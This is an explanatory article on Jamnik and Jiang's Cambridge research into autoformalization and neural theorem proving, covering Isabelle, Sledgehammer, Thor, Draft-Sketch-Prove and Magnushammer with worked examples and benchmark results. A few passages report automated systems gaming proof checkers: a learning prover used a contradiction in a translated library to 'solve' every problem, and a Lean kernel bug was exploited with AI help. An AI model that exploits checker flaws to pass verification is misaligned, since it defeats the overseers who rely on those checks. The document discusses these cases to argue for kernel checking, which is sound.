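# Mateja Jamnik's work with Albert Jiang on autoformalization and neural theorem proving

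## Proof assistants, language models and the Cambridge collaboration

In neural theorem proving, a trained neural network proposes the steps of a mathematical proof and a second program checks them. Autoformalization, a related task, is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary prose into the formal language that the checking program reads. Between 2021 and 2024 Albert Qiaochu Jiang, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, worked on both with Wenda Li, a postdoctoral researcher there, and with Yuhuai Wu, Christian Szegedy and others in industry. Jiang's supervisor was Mateja Jamnik, who has been Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Cambridge since October 2019 and whose own doctorate was on proofs by diagram.

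Language models can write mathematics that looks right but is wrong. In the doctoral thesis *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation* (2024), Jiang asked how they could still automate mathematical reasoning in a way that people can trust. The answer was mostly to have the models write proofs for a formal checker, which rejects faulty proofs even when they look plausible.

### What a proof assistant checks

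That checker is a proof assistant, software in which people or programs state definitions and theorems in a precise logical language and write formal proofs whose every step the software can verify. The user declares a theorem, which becomes a goal. Each proof step either closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Isabelle and Lean are both proof assistants. Most of the work described here uses Isabelle, which began at Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich.

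Proof assistants are large programs, and large programs have bugs. To keep bugs from producing false theorems, Isabelle uses a design from Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system whose designer, Robin Milner, made "theorem" a protected type of data. The programming language ensures that a program can create a theorem only by taking an axiom or by applying a rule of inference to theorems it already has. A small body of code, called the kernel, implements those rules. A fault outside the kernel, including in the search tools or the neural network, may make a proof fail, but it can't create a false theorem. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Lawrence Paulson (2022) of Cambridge, Isabelle's original author, compares this design with one in which the proof assistant stores the whole low-level proof so that a sceptic can check it with an independent program. Lean's users have several such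 programs, including a reference kernel in C++ and others in Rust and in Lean itself (Lean, 2026).

Even small kernels occasionally have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The proof exploited a fault in how the kernel handled one kind of type definition. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the independent checker nanoda did not share that fault, but Kumar got past nanoda too, using an unrelated bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying that Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance and that they pushed a fix one hour after the report. In his Machine Logic blog post on the affair, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson concedes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle too. A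 kernel's acceptance of a proof is therefore very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but a little short of certainty. The remaining risk probably deserves more attention when a machine writes the proof, because a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug in the kernel.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Paulson ranks this as the most important remaining worry, since if the definitions and statements are wrong, "the proofs mean nothing". Autoformalization faces this problem directly.

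An automated theorem prover takes a single hard problem and searches for a proof by itself, usually in first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of some kind but not directly about all functions or all sets of them. Proof assistants use richer logics, in which people can build whole theories, but Paulson and Blanchette describe the proving as "extremely laborious" in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer*.

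### The square root of 2, and one call to Sledgehammer

*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes an Isabelle proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, adapted from *ISARSTEP* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020). The ancient informal proof assumes that √2 is a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then shows that a and b are both even, which contradicts the assumption. In the formal version, a person writes the claims in the left-hand column below, and a tool called Sledgehammer supplies the right-hand column.

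| Claim written by a person | Justification found by Sledgehammer |
|---|---|
| √2 = a/b for some integers a and b with no common factor, b ≠ 0 | two library facts |
| 2 = a²/b² | three library facts |
| b² ≠ 0 | a built-in method, no named facts |
| 2b² = a² | the second line and nine library facts |
| a is even | two library facts |
| a = 2c for some integer c | a built-in method |
| b² = 2c² | a built-in method |
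| b is even | two library facts |
| contradiction | a built-in method |

The left-hand column is close to what a textbook would print, and the right-hand column shows what a textbook leaves out. In the fourth line, multiplying both sides by b² requires nine facts from the library, several of them routine facts about treating integers as real numbers. Premise selection is the task of finding the few facts a step needs among everything already proved, and doing it by hand requires knowing the library very well.

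Sledgehammer is a hammer, a tool that sends a goal to external automated theorem provers and reconstructs the proofs they find inside the proof assistant. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) still ranks it as the most successful hammer in use. An example from *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a single call: if 4 divides a, then 2 divides a.

1. Sledgehammer filters the library. In the version that Paulson and Blanchette describe, it scores each theorem by how many symbols (such as "divides") the theorem shares with the goal, and gives unusual symbols more weight. It then repeats the scoring to bring in theorems related to those it has just chosen. The library held about 10,000 theorems at the time, and a few hundred might survive.
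2. It translates the goal and the surviving facts into the simpler logics that outside provers can read.
3. It runs several provers at once, among them E, SPASS, Vampire and Z3. Variety pays: three provers running for five seconds solved as many problems as the best one did in two minutes.
4. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer throws the proof away and keeps only the list of facts that the proof used. Here there are two, that divisibility is transitive and that 4 is even.
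5. A weaker prover inside Isabelle finds its own proof from that short list, and the kernel checks every inference. The user gets back one line of proof text.

Nothing in the first four steps has to be correct. If an outside prover makes a mistake, the fifth step fails and the user loses a few seconds. Early versions relied heavily on that check. Their translation dropped most of the information about types (whether a symbol stands for a number, a list and so on) because it swamped the formulas, and without it the provers could sometimes "prove" false things. Josef Urban once tried a prover that learns from its own successes on Sledgehammer's test problems. It found a contradiction in the translated library and used it repeatedly to solve every problem. Isabelle's developers have since made the translations sound, as Paulson recounts in *Sledgehammer* (2022), but the episode is a good argument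 for having a kernel check any proof that a learning system produces.

Sledgehammer rebuilds the outside provers' proofs in Isabelle instead of accepting them as they are, and about 10% were lost in this step. On 1,240 test goals, it succeeded with 52% overall and with 38% of those that Isabelle's standard methods couldn't already handle. It also works on one goal at a time, so the choice and order of claims in the left-hand column of the table have to come from somewhere else.

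### Language models that prove step by step

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained a language model to produce a proof step when given a goal. Their system, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a very simple formal system in which every proof step substitutes terms into a known theorem. They trained the model on about 3 million proof steps from some 38,000 proofs.

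Their worked example is 3 + 2 = 5. One useful step is to apply the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. But equal to which third thing? The proof in the library picks 4 + 1, which leaves two easier goals:

- 3 + 2 = 4 + 1
- 4 + 1 = 5

The second is the definition of 5. The term 4 + 1 does not appear in the original goal, so a mechanical procedure has trouble finding it, but a language model trained on many proofs may well generate it. This ability to produce new terms was the main reason for trying language models.

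A single guess is often wrong, so GPT-f embeds the model in a search. The program takes an open goal, samples 32 candidate steps from the model, discards the invalid ones and puts the resulting subgoals in a queue. It then has to decide which goal to work on next. Suppose the search reached a goal by k steps, to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₖ. The goal's score is

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ

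and the program takes the goal with the highest score. This is best-first search. A goal reached by two steps of probability 0.5 and 0.2 scores about −2.30, and a goal reached by one step of probability 0.15 scores about −1.90, so the second goes first even though its step looked less likely than either of the others. Every extra step lowers the score, and the search therefore tends to explore widely before it goes deep.

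GPT-f proved 56.22% of the theorems in a held-out test set, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system on Metamath. Polu and Sutskever also found that training the model first on ordinary web text helped, and that informal mathematics and code helped more. So some of what a model learns from informal writing carries over to formal proof, which is encouraging for researchers with few formal proofs to train on.

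Jiang, Li, Jesse Michael Han and Wu applied this approach to Isabelle in 2021 with a system called LISA. The model reads Isabelle's current proof state (the open goals and what is known so far) and writes the next proof step. Much of the contribution was software, described in *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, that lets an outside program control Isabelle one step at a time and extract training data from existing proofs. LISA's model was small, with 163 million parameters. *Thor*, a later paper by Jiang and colleagues, reports that LISA proved 33.2% of the test theorems.

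### Two benchmarks and very little data

Those theorems come from the PISA dataset, which shares its name with the software. It combines Isabelle's standard library with the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of developments submitted by Isabelle users. *HybridProver* (2025) reports around 70,000 theorems in the standard library and 170,000 in the Archive. The standard library is used only for training. The Archive's theorems are split at random, with 95% for training, 1% for validation and 4% for testing, so a test theorem may closely resemble some in the training set. The *Thor* experiments used 3,000 of the test theorems. Much of the dataset concerns the correctness of software and hardware, so a PISA score partly measures skill at a kind of proof that most mathematicians never write.

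The other benchmark, miniF2F, is closer to what people usually mean by solving maths problems. It has 488 problems at the level of school competitions, each stated in several formal languages, with half for validation and half for testing. Of these, 260 come from MATH (an existing collection of competition problems), 160 come from actual contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 68 were written for the benchmark. They range from finding the remainder when 1529 is divided by 6 to a 1959 Olympiad problem, proving that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be reduced for any natural number n. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* reports fixing numerous errors in the formal statements, but its experiments used the original version so that others could compare results.

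Both benchmarks are small because little formal mathematics exists. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) puts the Archive of Formal Proofs at 180 MB, less than 0.18% of the training data for Codex, OpenAI's programming model of the time. GPT-f's pre-training text included 10 GB of mathematics papers, over fifty times the size of the Archive. Few people can write formal proofs, and large projects take specialists years. The lack of paired text was a worse problem for training a translator, since almost no informal mathematics was matched with its formal counterpart.

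This shortage explains most of what the Cambridge group did next. Because formal proofs were too scarce to teach a model everything, the group tried giving part of the job to tools that need no training data, such as Sledgehammer, and also tried using the large body of existing informal mathematics. The Archive has since grown to nearly 4 million lines, according to Paulson's *ALEXANDRIA*, but *Enhancing Neural Theorem Proving via High-Quality Proof Selection and Verifier Feedback*, a 2026 conference paper, still describes progress in Isabelle as limited and the raw proof collections as highly imbalanced.

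### Who did what

Jiang's thesis, dated August 2024, lists Jamnik and Li as advisers. It opens with a study in which people used language models interactively on informal mathematics. The models were good at recall and at handling loosely worded requests, but poor at complex reasoning and algebra. The systems in the rest of the thesis divide the work according to these strengths and weaknesses.

Jamnik is a co-author of four of the papers behind those systems:

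- *Thor*, which joins a language model to Sledgehammer
- *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, on translating problem statements
- *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which turns informal proofs into formal outlines
- *Multilanguage Diversity Benefits Autoformalization*, which builds a large set of paired informal and formal statements

She is not an author of LISA, nor of Magnushammer, a learned replacement for Sledgehammer's premise selection that also appears in the thesis.

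Many of the other authors worked in industry, and companies also supplied some of the largest models. Wu, Szegedy, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats were at Google when they worked on the autoformalization paper, and Wu also had a post at Stanford. *Thor*'s co-authors included Szymon Tworkowski and Konrad Czechowski of the University of Warsaw and two researchers from other Polish institutes. Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample of Meta co-wrote *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, on which Jiang listed Meta as a second affiliation. Jiang's Cambridge student page also lists a part-time position at the AI company Mistral.

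Some of the collaboration's funding came from ALEXANDRIA, Paulson's project to make formal proof attractive to working mathematicians. The European Research Council awarded it €2.4 million, according to a University of Cambridge poster, and it ran for six years from September 2017. Li was one of its postdocs and Jiang an associated member, and the grant supported both of them during their work on *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. Jiang also held a studentship from Peterhouse, a Cambridge college. Jamnik is not on Paulson's list of the team, though he supervised her Cambridge diploma in 1994–95. In *The End (?) of the ALEXANDRIA project* (2023), Paulson counts the papers on proof synthesis and autoformalization among the project's results but cautions that this work was "still at the research stage".

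It is hard to tell from outside how much of the technical work was Jamnik's own. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* includes an itemised list of contributions, which credits Jiang with the idea of using proof sketches and with the experiments, Sean Welleck with the first version of the pipeline, Jiang and Li with the final prompts, and Wu and Lample with directing the project. It lists Jamnik only as Jiang's PhD supervisor, though supervision can shape a research programme in ways that such a list doesn't record.

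## 2022: Thor, and training it on automatically translated problems

LISA, like GPT-f before it, had to write out every proof step in full, including the names of any library facts the step used. Language models were very bad at naming these facts. Jiang and colleagues found that 28.2% of a model's steps advanced the proof when they cited no facts, compared with 1.9% when they cited some. The library was too big for a model to memorise. Putting the likely candidates into the model's input didn't work either, because the 300 or so facts that a hammer considers can run to well over 10,000 characters with their definitions, and the models of the time could read only a few thousand.

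Thor, which the group released in May 2022, leaves those steps to Sledgehammer.

### Teaching a model when to call the hammer

Thor is a language model that can call Sledgehammer as one of its proof steps. To learn when to do so, it needs training proofs that contain such calls, so Jiang and colleagues rewrote the existing ones:

1. Take a step from an existing proof, together with the proof state before it.
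2. Run the hammer on that state.
3. If the hammer succeeds, replace the step with a marker that means "call the hammer". If it fails, leave the step alone.

In the proof that √2 is irrational, for example, the justification for "a is even" names a proof method and two library facts. After the rewriting, the model gets the same proof state but has to output only the marker. Running a hammer on every step of a large library is slow, but in Isabelle a text search for "metis", "meson" and "smt" finds the steps to replace, because in practice these proof methods occur only in lines that Sledgehammer generated.

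At test time, Thor uses best-first search, as GPT-f does. Whenever the model outputs the marker, Thor runs Sledgehammer on the current goal for up to 30 seconds.

| System | PISA | miniF2F (test half) |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| At least one of the two | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% | 29.9% |

The language model alone beat LISA's 33.2% on PISA, probably because it was more than four times larger. The last two rows show that Thor led by 8.2 points on PISA, so at least 8.2% of the theorems were ones it proved after both of its parts had failed on them separately. One of these theorems is that removing the largest element from a non-empty weight-balanced tree, a way of storing data, reduces the tree's size by one. The model argued by induction on the tree and simplified the resulting cases, and Sledgehammer proved what remained.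 As Jiang and colleagues had hoped, Thor's advantage over the plain language model was on proofs that used more than one library fact. It found several times as many of these, and about the same number of the proofs that used one or none.

In a variant, the model trained on the original proofs and so also learned to name the facts, although Sledgehammer still took over whenever one of the three method names appeared. This version scored 55.4%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning an irrelevant extra task hurts the model. That may be right, but the difference is small, and lowering the randomness of the model's sampling reduced the score by almost as much (1.3 points). The variant does show that learning to pick facts brings no benefit if another tool picks them anyway. This doesn't rule out a benefit from a separate model that specialises in picking facts, and the group later added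 one, Magnushammer, to Thor.

Thor gained much less on miniF2F. Competition problems tend to depend more on clever algebra than on obscure library facts. Thor's training proofs probably contained little that resembled them, so it needed more suitable problems to train on.

A rival system by Stanislas Polu and colleagues had scored 29.6% on miniF2F using expert iteration, which means repeatedly training a prover on the checked proofs it found itself. This method requires a supply of formal problems, and Polu and colleagues used problems written by people. Jiang and colleagues estimated that writing 300 such problems for Isabelle would take 100 hours of human work. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues had a language model write the problems instead.

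### Translating competition problems with Codex

Wu and colleagues translated the problems by few-shot prompting, without training a model to translate. In few-shot prompting, the user shows a model a few examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. Their prompt contained some English problems, each followed by its Isabelle version, and then a new problem with a request to translate it. Most competition problems ask for a number, whereas a theorem has to make a claim, so they added the answer to the end of each question. They tried this with OpenAI's Codex and three sizes of Google's PaLM.

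One test was a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Codex translated perfectly:

| English problem | Codex's Isabelle |
|---|---|
| f takes non-negative integers to non-negative integers | `fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"` |
| f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n | `assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"` |
| prove that no such f exists | `shows False` |

The last line is clever because Codex expressed "no such function exists" by assuming that one does and asking for a contradiction, even though the two examples in the prompt were little more than changes of notation. Wu and colleagues searched the web for this and other translations and found no copies, so the model had probably not memorised them.

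Another problem begins "Let f be a linear function". Codex translated this as `linear f`, a name that Wu and colleagues describe as made up. They then added one more example to the prompt, about a line through two points, in which the Isabelle version spelled out that f(x) = ax + b. Codex then wrote the linear function the same way and translated the problem correctly, even though the new example never used the phrase "linear function".

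To measure how often the method worked, Wu and colleagues checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand: 50 each from algebra, number theory and intermediate algebra. They judged 38 to be perfect, or 25.3%. The other 112 fell into these categories:

| Problem with the translation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Failed to match an informal concept to Isabelle's version of it | 46 |
| Applied a function wrongly | 35 |
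| Missing or inconsistent assumption | 26 |
| Unclear or incomplete source problem | 26 |
| Syntax or type error | 20 |
| Concept not defined in Isabelle | 15 |
| Other | 9 |

The categories overlap, which is why they add up to 177. Only 20 cases involved syntax or type errors, even though Codex had been trained on so little Isabelle. Codex had more trouble choosing the right concept. In one case, the problem was to find the smallest four-digit number divisible by 47, which is 1034, and Codex left out "smallest".

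The count of 38 may be slightly too high. One translation that Wu and colleagues list as perfect, about the 100th decimal digit of 1/7, assumes that a natural number x equals 10¹⁰⁰/7. That is not a whole number, so the assumption can never hold and the theorem is vacuously true. The human-written examples in the prompt also had slips. In one, the English problem is to find f(f(f(f(4)))), which is 1, but the Isabelle version only states that f(4) = −1. Both statements are true of the function, but they are different theorems.

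Wu and colleagues also tried informalization, the reverse translation from formal language into ordinary mathematical prose. An Isabelle expert picked 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions, most of them much more advanced than the competition problems. Codex turned 36 into coherent English, and 29 of the 38 were more or less correct. The standard was looser than for formalization, because Wu and colleagues assumed that a human reader would fill in obvious context. For example, Codex translated Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in both directions. According to the theorem, a continuous function from a non-empty compact convex set to itself maps some point to itself. Codex's English version left out "non-empty", which few readers would mind, but its Isabelle version left out the assumption that the function maps the set to itself, without which the theorem is false.

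### Expert iteration on the translated problems

Codex translated problems correctly a quarter of the time, which was good enough to help train Thor. Wu and colleagues had it translate 3,908 problems from the training part of the MATH collection, and Isabelle accepted the syntax of 3,363 of the translations. At the rate Jiang and colleagues had estimated, people would have needed about 1,300 hours to formalise that many problems.

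The training then went as follows:

1. Thor tried to prove all 3,363 statements and succeeded with 782.
2. Wu and colleagues added those proofs to the PISA training data and trained a second version of Thor on the mixture.
3. The second version proved 1,011 of the statements.
4. They pooled the proofs from both rounds, removed duplicates and trained a third version, again starting from the original Thor.

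The original Thor scored 29.9% on the miniF2F test set, solving 73 of its 244 problems. The second version scored 34.0% (83 problems) and the third 35.2% (86 problems), the best result on the benchmark at the time. Training on the translated problems therefore raised Thor's score by 5.3 points. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as "from 29.6% to 35.2%", but 29.6% is the score of Polu and colleagues' system.

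Much of the gain probably came from training on the right kind of problem, since the translated problems and over half of miniF2F had the same source. The result is still useful. Proof search took 3,200 of the project's 3,920 hours on Google's AI chips, and no person had to write any of the new training problems.

Wu and colleagues don't explain why so many wrong translations helped, but two of their examples illustrate a likely reason. Without the word "smallest", the problem about 47 becomes the claim that every four-digit multiple of 47 equals 1034. This is false, so no prover can prove it and it never enters the training data. The second problem says that two three-digit palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) have the product 436,995, and asks for their sum. Codex dropped the condition that they are palindromes, but the theorem is still true, because 436,995 is the product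 of two three-digit numbers in only one way, 585 × 747, so the sum must be 1332. A prover can therefore learn correct steps from a proof of this theorem, even though the translation is unfaithful.

If this is right, faithfulness matters much less for training a prover than for almost any other use of autoformalization. Some wrong translations are still a waste, such as those with impossible assumptions, from which anything follows. Wu and colleagues did not compare their results with training on faithful translations only, so it isn't clear how much the errors hurt the prover's performance. It also mattered that they retrained only the prover, not Codex, because a translator trained on its own mistranslations could get steadily worse.

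### How new the idea was

Szegedy had warned of that danger in 2019, three years before he co-wrote the paper with Jamnik. The idea of autoformalization is even older. In Starreveld (2025), *Bringing mathematical intuition into AI models*, an interview for a Dutch mathematics journal, Jamnik says that "we pioneered a technique called 'autoformalization'". Whether her claim is fair depends on what counts as the technique.

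In a 2019 draft of a position paper, Szegedy traces the goal of autoformalization to a 1961 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy that computers should check mathematical proofs. He also mentions doctoral theses from 1990 and 2004 that attempted parts of it without producing a usable system. *Developing Corpus-based Translation Methods between Informal and Formal Mathematics* (2014) describes a project that would learn the translation from data, starting with a dictionary of over 200 concepts that the mathematician Thomas Hales had matched by hand between his book on the Kepler conjecture and the conjecture's formal proof.

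Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) then tried neural networks in *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*. They trained one on about a million pairs of sentences, and it reproduced 65.73% of the test sentences exactly. The test was easier than that figure suggests, because a program had generated the "informal" sentences from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 54.3% of the test sentences also appeared in the training data. In one typical configuration, accuracy fell from 57.7% on all test sentences to 37.6% on those that weren't in the training data.

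In a follow-up, *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar*, Wang, Brown and colleagues (2019) tried to translate 131 human-written statements from ProofWiki, a website of proofs. Because they had almost no paired examples of this kind, they used methods that learn from unpaired text. None of the translations matched the reference exactly. They also write that they "coin this research effort as *autoformalization*", though the word was already in a heading of the 2018 paper.

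The published position paper, Szegedy (2020), *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argues that learning to translate mathematics and learning to prove it could reinforce each other. The expert iteration of 2022 was a first step in that direction, in which translation improved proving but proving did not yet improve translation. In the 2019 draft, Szegedy considers translating text straight into formal statements and calls this "unlikely to work in practice", because mathematical prose depends so heavily on context. He instead proposed a system that would turn an image of the page into a list of numbers and search for true formal statements that matched it.

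The 2022 paper took the direct route. It used a general-purpose language model that had not been trained for the task and had almost no paired text to learn from. The model correctly translated a quarter of a set of human-written problems, and training a prover on such translations improved it. This was new, so Jamnik's claim is reasonable if it refers to the technique she describes in the interview, which "uses LLMs to formalize informal mathematics". She shares the credit with six co-authors. They did not invent the idea or the word "autoformalization", and others had already tried it with neural networks.

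### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Evaluating translations has become a separate research problem. Checking them by hand is slow, and comparing their wording with a reference translation is unreliable, since leaving out a single "not" reverses the meaning but hardly changes the score.

When a trusted formal version of a statement exists, a program can check a translation by trying to prove that the two imply each other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, explain that a true translation can pass this test even if it is about something else. For example, "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" imply each other, because both are true and a prover can prove either one without using the other. Stronger provers make this problem worse. Li and colleagues' own test accepts two statements only if a chain of small permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation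 from the library, leads from each to the other. On 1,303 labelled pairs, it accepted no wrong translations and 65.6% of the right ones. When a language model wrote the proofs and a program audited every step, the second figure rose to 81.1% on a slightly different set. But a translation that copies a mistake in the trusted version will still pass.

Most mathematics has no trusted formal version to compare translations against, so *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as correct if Lean accepted it as well formed and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of 59, this verdict agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. Much higher agreement could hardly be expected, since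 pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in only 76% to 91% of cases.

By this measure, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated between 20% and 27% of the statements correctly in a single attempt, while models built specially for formalization translated 10% to 14% correctly. An agent based on GPT-5.2 reached 57.7% with tools to search the library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the agent's translations, but human reviewers confirmed that most of those accepted but scored as incorrect were indeed wrong. Error messages push a model towards anything that Lean will accept, which may not match the meaning of the textbook statement. Aristotle, a 2025 system from Harmonic, did better still, with a majority of human reviewers judging 47 of 59 translations faithful.

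The newest models don't need this help. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the single-attempt translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. The 2022 figure of 25.3% was for school competition problems, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise from 25.3% to 83%.

Even 83% is likely too low, because most of the measured error for the best systems now comes from the judge, GPT-5.2. It rejected 54 of the two models' translations that Lean had accepted, and a second review found translation errors in only 4 of them. If the other 50 are sound, the true figure is above 90%. One of the second reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, which calls for some caution, though Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review against human verdicts. They also found nine pairs of translations that Lean proved equivalent but GPT-5.2 had graded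 differently.

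## 2022 to 2024: proof sketches, learned premise selection and a larger translation dataset

The competition problems that Wu and colleagues translated came with worked solutions in English, but Thor did not use them. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, released in October 2022 and published at the ICLR conference in 2023, Jiang and colleagues used informal proofs like these to guide an automated prover.

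### From an informal draft to a checked proof

The method takes a problem in both English and Isabelle, so it doesn't have to translate the statement. It then has three stages:

1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an informal proof. The main model was Minerva, which Google had trained on mathematical text, and it wrote 100 drafts for each problem.
2. **Sketch.** Codex turns the draft into a proof sketch, a formal outline that states the intermediate claims and leaves their proofs blank. Its prompt contains three examples from a pool of 20 that people wrote by hand. In these examples, each piece of the informal proof appears as a comment just above the matching formal claims.
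3. **Prove.** An automated prover tries to fill each blank. It runs 11 standard Isabelle methods for up to 10 seconds each, then Sledgehammer for up to two minutes. If any blank remains, the attempt fails.

The 1959 Olympiad problem asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be reduced, which means that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the two numbers is 1. A version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters drafted a proof by the Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder:

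21n + 4 = 1 × (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)

14n + 3 = 2 × (7n + 1) + 1

Any number that divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 must also divide 7n + 1, and therefore 1. Codex turned the draft into the claims on the left, and the automated prover supplied the justifications on the right.

| Claim in Codex's sketch | Justification found by the prover |
|---|---|
| 21n + 4 = 1 × (14n + 3) + 7n + 1 | a built-in method |
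| 14n + 3 = 2 × (7n + 1) + 1 | a built-in method |
| gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1 | a built-in method |
| gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = 1 | the first two claims and about ten library facts |
| the theorem | a built-in method |

Jiang and colleagues think it highly unlikely that either Codex or the automated prover could have finished this proof alone.

The human proof of the same problem never led to a valid formal proof. It is one line, which uses the common notation (a, b) for the greatest common divisor: (21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 1) = 1. In one attempt, Codex copied this notation into the sketch. But in Isabelle, (a, b) is an ordered pair, so the first claim implied that 21n + 4 equals 7n + 1, which is false for every natural number n. Minerva's draft was easier to formalise because it spelled out the arithmetic.

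### Where the improvement came from

| Method | miniF2F (test half) |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| Thor after expert iteration | 35.2% |
| Full method, drafts by Codex | 35.3% |
| Full method, drafts by Minerva (540 billion parameters) | 38.9% |
| Full method, human drafts | 39.3% |
| Human drafts, but no comments in the sketches | 36.5% |
| Sketches without drafts | 34.0% |
| Complete proofs by Codex, without the automated prover | 30.3% |

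The success rate fell by 5.3 points without the drafts and by 9.0 without the automated prover. Even without drafts, the method beat the automated prover alone by 13.1 points, so Codex could often outline a proof with no informal proof to follow. Adding drafts written by Codex itself raised the success rate by only 1.3 points, or three problems, while good drafts helped more.

Beyond a certain quality, better drafts stopped helping. The largest Minerva model was better at mathematics than the 62-billion-parameter model, but drafts from each led to 199 proofs across both halves of miniF2F, compared with 200 from human drafts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the later stages had become the bottleneck. Having varied drafts still helped when they allowed 200 sketches per problem, with 100 drafts from the largest model leading to 209 proofs and the single human draft leading to 203.

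### Valid proofs from bad drafts

Jiang and colleagues also read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to valid formal proofs. Only 29 were correct, while 16 contained a clear error and 5 were nonsense that restated the conclusion.

This is possible because Isabelle ignores comments, and the kernel checks only the formal claims and their justifications. In 13 of the 21 bad cases, the sketch made little use of the draft and the automated prover could find a proof by itself. One such draft reads, in full, "By definition, 1529 ≡ 5 (mod 6)", and Isabelle calculated the remainder. In the other 8 cases, Codex skipped the faulty steps or replaced them with correct ones.

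One correction that Jiang and colleagues give as an example is less impressive than it sounds. The problem was to show that 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ when x > −1. Minerva tried induction, but started at n = 1 instead of 0 and got the algebra wrong. Codex started at 0 and left the rest blank. The automated prover then filled the blank by citing Bernoulli's inequality from the library, which is the statement to be proved.

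A checked proof therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not that the draft was sound. A successful run could mislead someone checking their own argument. The evidence is somewhat better for harder problems. After Jiang and colleagues excluded problems that the automated prover could solve directly, 21 of the remaining 27 drafts were correct and 6 had small errors.

### Had the models seen the proofs before?

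In *More papers on autoformalization*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, Rute (2022) praised the work but objected that many miniF2F problems are famous and that people have discussed their solutions online for years. The 1959 problem is an obvious example. Rute thought it unlikely that Codex had seen the Isabelle proofs, but was certain that the models' training data included some of the theorems in ordinary language. If so, miniF2F partly tests whether a system can recall an informal proof and formalise it, which puts Sledgehammer at a disadvantage because it has no proofs to recall.

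Jiang replied the same day, 2 October, agreeing that readers should know about the possibility. He added that any leak would affect Minerva more than Codex, and that Codex did badly when it had to write complete formal proofs. Three days later he gave two further reasons to doubt that memorisation explained the results:

- Minerva's developers had reworded problems and changed their numbers, and found no convincing evidence that it relied on memory.
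- Codex's training data ended in June 2021, before miniF2F became public.

The paper's section on memorization relies on the same two points and concludes that it is "inappropriate" to attribute the models' abilities to memorization. Rute was not satisfied, because the tests of Minerva used problems that were not in its training data and so couldn't show what happens with problems that were in it. Rute suggested a cleaner experiment on the 2022 Polish maths exam, which was too new for the models to have seen.

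Rute's objection seems right about the drafts, though Jiang's answer about the sketches also seems right. The result with human drafts doesn't depend on Minerva's memory, and it supports the paper's main claim that an informal proof can guide a formal prover. The claim that a model's drafts are almost as useful as a person's is weaker, because Minerva may have been recalling what people had written.

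### Magnushammer and LeanHammer

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* and Thor both relied on Sledgehammer to find library facts. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) replaced Sledgehammer's hand-designed filter with a neural network. Jiang co-wrote the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2024.

Magnushammer chooses facts in two steps. The network first turns the current proof state into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with a vector for each of the 30,000 to 50,000 facts typically available. The measure is cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction:

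similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This step is fast because the program can compute the facts' vectors in advance. The program keeps the 1,024 most similar facts. The network then processes the proof state together with each of these facts and estimates how likely the fact is to be useful. This is more accurate but much slower, so Magnushammer does it only for the shortlist.

Finally, Magnushammer gives the top-ranked fact, the top two, the top four and so on to Isabelle's own proof methods, not to outside provers, with two seconds for each attempt.

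Magnushammer's network learned from 4.4 million pairs of a proof state and a useful fact. Training moved the two vectors in each pair closer together and pushed the proof state's vector away from those of facts that its proof didn't use. About three-quarters of the pairs came from proofs generated by Sledgehammer, the tool that Magnushammer was meant to replace.

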